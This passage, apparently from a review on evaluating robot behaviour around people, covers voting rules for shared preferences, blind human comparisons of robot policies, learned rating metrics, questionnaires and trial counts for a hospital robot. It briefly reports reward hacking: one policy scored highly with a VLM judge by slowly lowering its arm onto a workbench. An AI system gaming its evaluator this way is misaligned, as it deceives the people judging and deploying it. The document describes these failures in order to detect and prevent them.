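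The best objection to separate settings is that two people in the same kitchen can still disagree. The robot may also detect a change too late. Describing the scene and converting the rules into weights took about 13 seconds on average. At its normal speed, the robot would travel 3.1 metres in that time, nearly the whole kitchen route.

A second option is to set limits that apply to everyone and let people choose the robot's style within them. Sethuraman and colleagues also do a version of this, in which users can change the four weights but the system should reject any rule that conflicts with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. This suits differences in taste, but people can still disagree about the limits. A wheelchair user may be happy for a robot to pass within 30 centimetres, while a visitor wants two metres. A rule against collisions allows both distances, while a stricter rule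 protects the visitor by overriding the wheelchair user's preference. The approach survey found support in all three countries for staying out of people's intimate space, but a robot that helps someone dress has to enter it.

The robot could instead ask when it is unsure. Civit and colleagues suggest asking when there is a tie, and Sethuraman and colleagues suggest it when a new preference contradicts a stored rule, but neither group tested this with people. Questions interrupt the person who has to answer, and a passer-by may leave before the robot finishes asking. The robot also has to detect when it is unsure. In the mobility example, 0.66 against 0.63 isn't a tie, so the robot would stop the test without asking, even though the starting strengths were rough guesses.

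The remaining option is an explicit rule for collective choice. In the corridor with 55% of people in the first group, a majority vote would result in the fast pass. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would favour the middle behaviour, because nobody scores it below zero. Alternating between the fast and slow passes would give both groups an average score of 1, which is better than the middle behaviour, but someone who meets the robot only once wouldn't benefit from alternating.

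The strongest technical objection to adding up people's scores is that one person's scores may not be comparable with another's. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two options from how consistently someone chooses between them. A person who picks the fast pass 95% of the time gets a gap of 2.9, and one who picks it 73% of the time gets a gap of 1.0. Adding their scores would give the first person nearly three times as much influence, even though they may be more consistent without caring more. Counting each person's vote once avoids this but ignores how strongly people feel. None of these studies tested a collective choice rule on a physical robot.

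A hospital could still let patients, visitors and staff vote on how the robot moves through the corridor, where people can't avoid it. Each patient could choose how it behaves in their own room. In a shared room, the corridor rules would be a fairer default, since the robot also affects the patient in the next bed.

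## Testing the trained robot with people

Suppose a hospital has decided how its robot should pass people in a corridor and has trained a policy to do it. The reward model scores the new policy much higher than the old one. The higher scores show that the optimisation worked, but not that anyone in the corridor will notice an improvement. Some of the gain may come from reward hacking. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites the general form of this problem, Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The team therefore needs a test that played no part in the training.

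A different automatic judge can also be fooled. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, had a VLM score the progress of simulated robots. According to an appendix, a policy called Octo scored far higher than its rivals in one set of scenes by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way. (The main results put another policy first in those scenes, so the appendix may describe an earlier run.)

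A success rate is harder to game if a person checks each outcome, but it doesn't measure how the robot behaved. The most direct way to find out whether people prefer the new behaviour is to show them the old and new behaviour without telling them which is which.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

RoboArena has people compare robot policies at seven universities. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator sets up any scene and task they like, runs one policy, resets the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. They then score each attempt's progress from 0 to 100 and say which one they preferred and why.

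Evaluators made 612 comparisons between seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm. In 11% of comparisons, they preferred one of two attempts with equal progress scores, or the attempt with the lower score. Their reasons were often about how the robot did the task. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the policy that put it down beside the bowl because this seemed more natural. In both cases, a success rate would have treated the two attempts as equal.

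Evaluators chose their own tasks, so the ranking method has to allow for differences in difficulty. Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to do this:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sum_t \nu_t\, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t}), \qquad q_{A,t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)}}$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons that involve tasks of type $t$, and $q_{A,t}$ is the chance that policy A solves such a task. That chance depends on the policy's general ability $\theta_A$, its aptitude $\psi_{A,t}$ for that type of task, and the difficulty $\tau_t$ of that type. The algorithm infers all of these from the preferences.

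Suppose policy A has an ability of 1, policy B has an ability of 0, and neither has a particular aptitude. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds where B fails 37% of the time, and the reverse happens 13% of the time. On a task of difficulty 3, the figures are 11% and 4%, because both policies usually fail. A team that tests only very hard tasks will learn little about which policy is better.

About 100 comparisons were enough to produce a good ranking. Atreya and colleagues checked it against a ranking from 4,284 attempts, in which every policy had tried every task. But they based that larger ranking on progress scores, so the result doesn't show how many comparisons a team would need to detect a difference in gentleness or courtesy. That number could be much higher if the difference is subtle.

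Only one evaluator judged each pair, so RoboArena provides no measure of agreement between raters. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark in which three people independently score each recording without knowing which policy they are watching. The benchmark averages their scores, but a team testing manner should also report how much the scores differed, since an average can hide a split like the one in the corridor.

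Later tests are much larger. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, with up to 30 full-time operators. They also trained VLAs on the same demonstrations and tested them on four types of robot. The policies' rankings agreed only weakly across the robots and their tasks (Kendall's W of 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement). Rankings from before this training also poorly predicted the rankings after it. A hospital should therefore test the finished policy on the robot it plans to use.

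On a humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, so a success rate would have scored them all at zero. Their average progress, however, ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that choosing the most informative pairs of policies to compare reduced the robot time needed. This method reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 evaluations, compared with about 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly.

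### Blind comparisons in simulation

RobotArena ∞ avoids the physical work by turning videos of real robots into simulated scenes. Crowd workers made 8,749 comparisons between six policies in 70 of these scenes. For each comparison, they watched two videos side by side, described what each robot had done, and then chose the better attempt or called it a tie.

Each worker first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. Someone guessing between the two robots would pass only about 5% of the time, so the quiz should exclude most people who aren't paying attention. It doesn't show whether attentive people agree about close cases, and Jangir and colleagues report no figure for agreement between raters.

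They found that workers judged more accurately when they had to explain their choices in writing. They don't say by how much, but the change takes little extra effort. A final test usually involves fewer pairs than training, so a team could ask for a reason for each choice.

The workers and the VLM ranked the six policies in the same order. This supports using a VLM to screen out poor policies, but it scored only the robot's progress on the task, not how the robot carried it out. Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that simulators still model fine contact badly. Their check against physical robots covered only three policies on one task.

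Even an automatic test that closely matches real results can pick the wrong policy. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a neural network generates video of what would happen when a robot acts, and an AI judge scores the result. The scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But correlation measures agreement across all the policies, and a hospital will choose only one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates the worst mistake that a given correlation allows. In one test of four policies with a correlation of 0.971, the top-scoring policy could be about 0.30 worse than the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to let people compare the last few candidates.

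### Predicting people's ratings

A metric learned from human ratings could test a robot's manner more cheaply than a new study each time. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, trained a network to score a robot's whole trip through a room. They gathered 4,427 trips, 182 from real robots and the rest from simulators. They used simulators partly because it would be unethical to let a real robot endanger people. They also made more versions of the trips by removing walls.

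Raters watched an overhead video of each trip and scored it on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). The survey software paired each video with a randomly generated description of the robot's job, so the same movement could appear in different contexts. Rushing past someone might be reasonable for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment but not for one going to recharge.

To give the network this information, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into numbers for factors such as the urgency of the job, the right speed and the distance to keep from people. They tested the trained network on simulated trips past people at four speeds. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest trips scored close to zero, and the network penalised close passes less. It penalised high speed and close passes more heavily when the robot was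 carrying deadly virus samples or fragile objects.

These results are sensible, but they are the network's predictions rather than people's ratings of those trips. The language model had already generated estimates of the right speed and distance, so part of the pattern may come from it instead of the raters. Removing the numbers for urgency and speed raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing the information about collisions raised it to 0.190.

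The researchers checked raters' consistency by asking everyone to score the same 15 trips, five of them twice. They dropped 15 of the 49 raters for not scoring them all. For the rest, they measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Raters had to reach at least 0.1 with their own earlier answers and 0.2 with the group average. These thresholds are low, yet only 22 of the 49 raters remained. The filter probably removed many careless answers, but requiring agreement with the group can also exclude careful people with unusual preferences, such as someone who finds a fast robot alarming when most people don't.

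On trips left out of training, the network's scores differed from the ratings by 0.16 on average and had a correlation of 0.80 with them, compared with 0.37 for reaching the goal. On the 15 shared trips, the network came within 0.05 of the average rating, so differences between individual raters probably explain much of the larger error. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest using such a metric for training as well as testing, but a team that trains a robot on it would need a different test afterwards.

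### Judging how someone else feels

In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used predicted ratings to propose better robot behaviour. Their data came from 60 people who followed a robot guide through a warehouse in virtual reality and rated its competence along the way. Their model uses eight seconds of movement to predict whether the follower would rate the robot's competence at least 4 out of 5. It was right about 84% of the time for people whose data it had not been trained on.

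When the model predicts a low rating, the software looks for a way to raise the predicted chance of a high rating above 90% by slightly changing how the robot turns and approaches its goal. For example, a robot that is turning away from its goal might instead turn towards it and drive forward. The software considers only behaviour that occurs several times in the data.

The researchers tested these changes with 80 online participants, in two groups of 40. Each person watched an overhead view of ten scenes, in both the original and changed versions, and rated how competent they thought the follower would find the robot.

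| Scenes | Original behaviour | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The follower had given a low rating, as the model predicted | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| The follower had given a high rating, but the model predicted a low one | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The increases are large, but nobody in this test followed the robot. The viewers could see the goal marked on a map, which would make a direct route look competent. The follower in the changed videos moved as in the original, because the researchers couldn't know how a person would have responded. In one scene, the new path led towards a wall.

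The second row of the table is a more specific reason for caution. The people following the robot in those scenes had rated it 4 or 5, but viewers watching from above guessed that the followers would rate it only 2.69 on average. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the model had found further behaviour that an average user would want corrected. Another possibility is that viewers are poor at guessing how a follower feels. Each original rating came from one person, who may have been unusually generous, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

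### Questionnaires and guidelines

Researchers can ask people who met the robot to rate it. Many human-robot interaction researchers use the Godspeed questionnaire, from 2009, in which people rate a robot on scales between opposites such as "fake" and "natural". It produces scores for human-likeness, liveliness, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, people rate how well 18 adjectives fit the robot, and researchers group the answers into warmth, competence and discomfort.

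Critics of Godspeed point out that several of its scores tend to rise and fall together, so they may partly measure one general impression. Its safety questions cover how the person feels, such as anxious or relaxed, and someone can feel relaxed beside a dangerous robot. RoSAS separates its three qualities more clearly, but it also measures an impression of the whole robot. A friendly face could raise the warmth score without any change in behaviour, and a developer can't tell from a low score which movement to fix. Both questionnaires are more useful for comparing two policies on the same robot, with a few added questions about the qualities the team trained.

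Those added questions need testing too. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) recommend checking whether people give stable answers and whether each question measures what it is supposed to. They suggest wording the answers to fit the question, so the options for "How safe was the robot's motion?" could run from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". They also advise keeping surveys short, because long ones produce less reliable answers and frequent ones discourage people from taking part.

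Their guidelines name eight things to assess: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of others, initiative in resolving conflicts, and suitability to the context. The context determines how much each of the other seven matters.

Francis and colleagues recommend starting with standard measures in simulation, such as collisions, path length and distance from people, to reject bad policies before testing them with people. Learned metrics can help refine the remaining policies. Once the robot is reliable, people should rate it using a tested survey. Francis and colleagues consider ratings from people who experience the robot directly the gold standard, but few of the social navigation systems described earlier have met it. They also recommend reporting the spread of results as well as the averages.

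### How many trials are enough

In the knife-peeling study, the corrected policy succeeded in all five of its trials on apples. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. When all $n$ trials succeed, the upper end is 100%, and a common formula, the Wilson interval, puts the lower end at

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{5}{5 + 3.84} \approx 0.57$$

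By the Wilson formula, five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 57% to 100%. A more cautious method gives a lower limit of 48%. The robot would need 35 successes in a row to raise the Wilson lower limit above 90%.

Measuring preferences also takes large samples. If people prefer the new policy in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so the true preference could be close to an even split. That calculation assumes 100 independent judgements. Ten people making ten comparisons each would provide less information, because one person's answers tend to be alike. When two policies are similar, adding trials may not show which is better. *AnyRank* (2026) describes two policies for pushing a coaster to a mug that were too close to tell apart after 50 trials each.

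### A checklist for the hospital

1. Recruit new people who didn't rate the training data or help to develop the robot. Francis and colleagues pass on reports of robots that had a good record around their developers and then ran into visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the way.

2. Test live encounters on the ward instead of relying on video. Alternate the old and new policies in random order, without telling people which one is running, and give them somewhere to go.

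3. Include bystanders. Ask people the robot passed as well as those it served, and count how often someone stops, slows down or steps aside. Someone who makes way out of habit may not think to mention it.

4. Repeat the test after a week and again after several months. People may find a robot charming at first and tiresome later, or learn to work around its faults. Continue to run the old policy occasionally, since ratings that rise equally for both policies suggest that people have adapted. Test some newcomers each time as well.

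5. Look separately for rare harmful events. If nobody is hurt in 300 encounters, the true rate could still be about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless encounters, or 150 days at 200 a day. Test dangerous situations in simulation and with dummies first, have someone ready to stop the robot during live trials, and record near misses.
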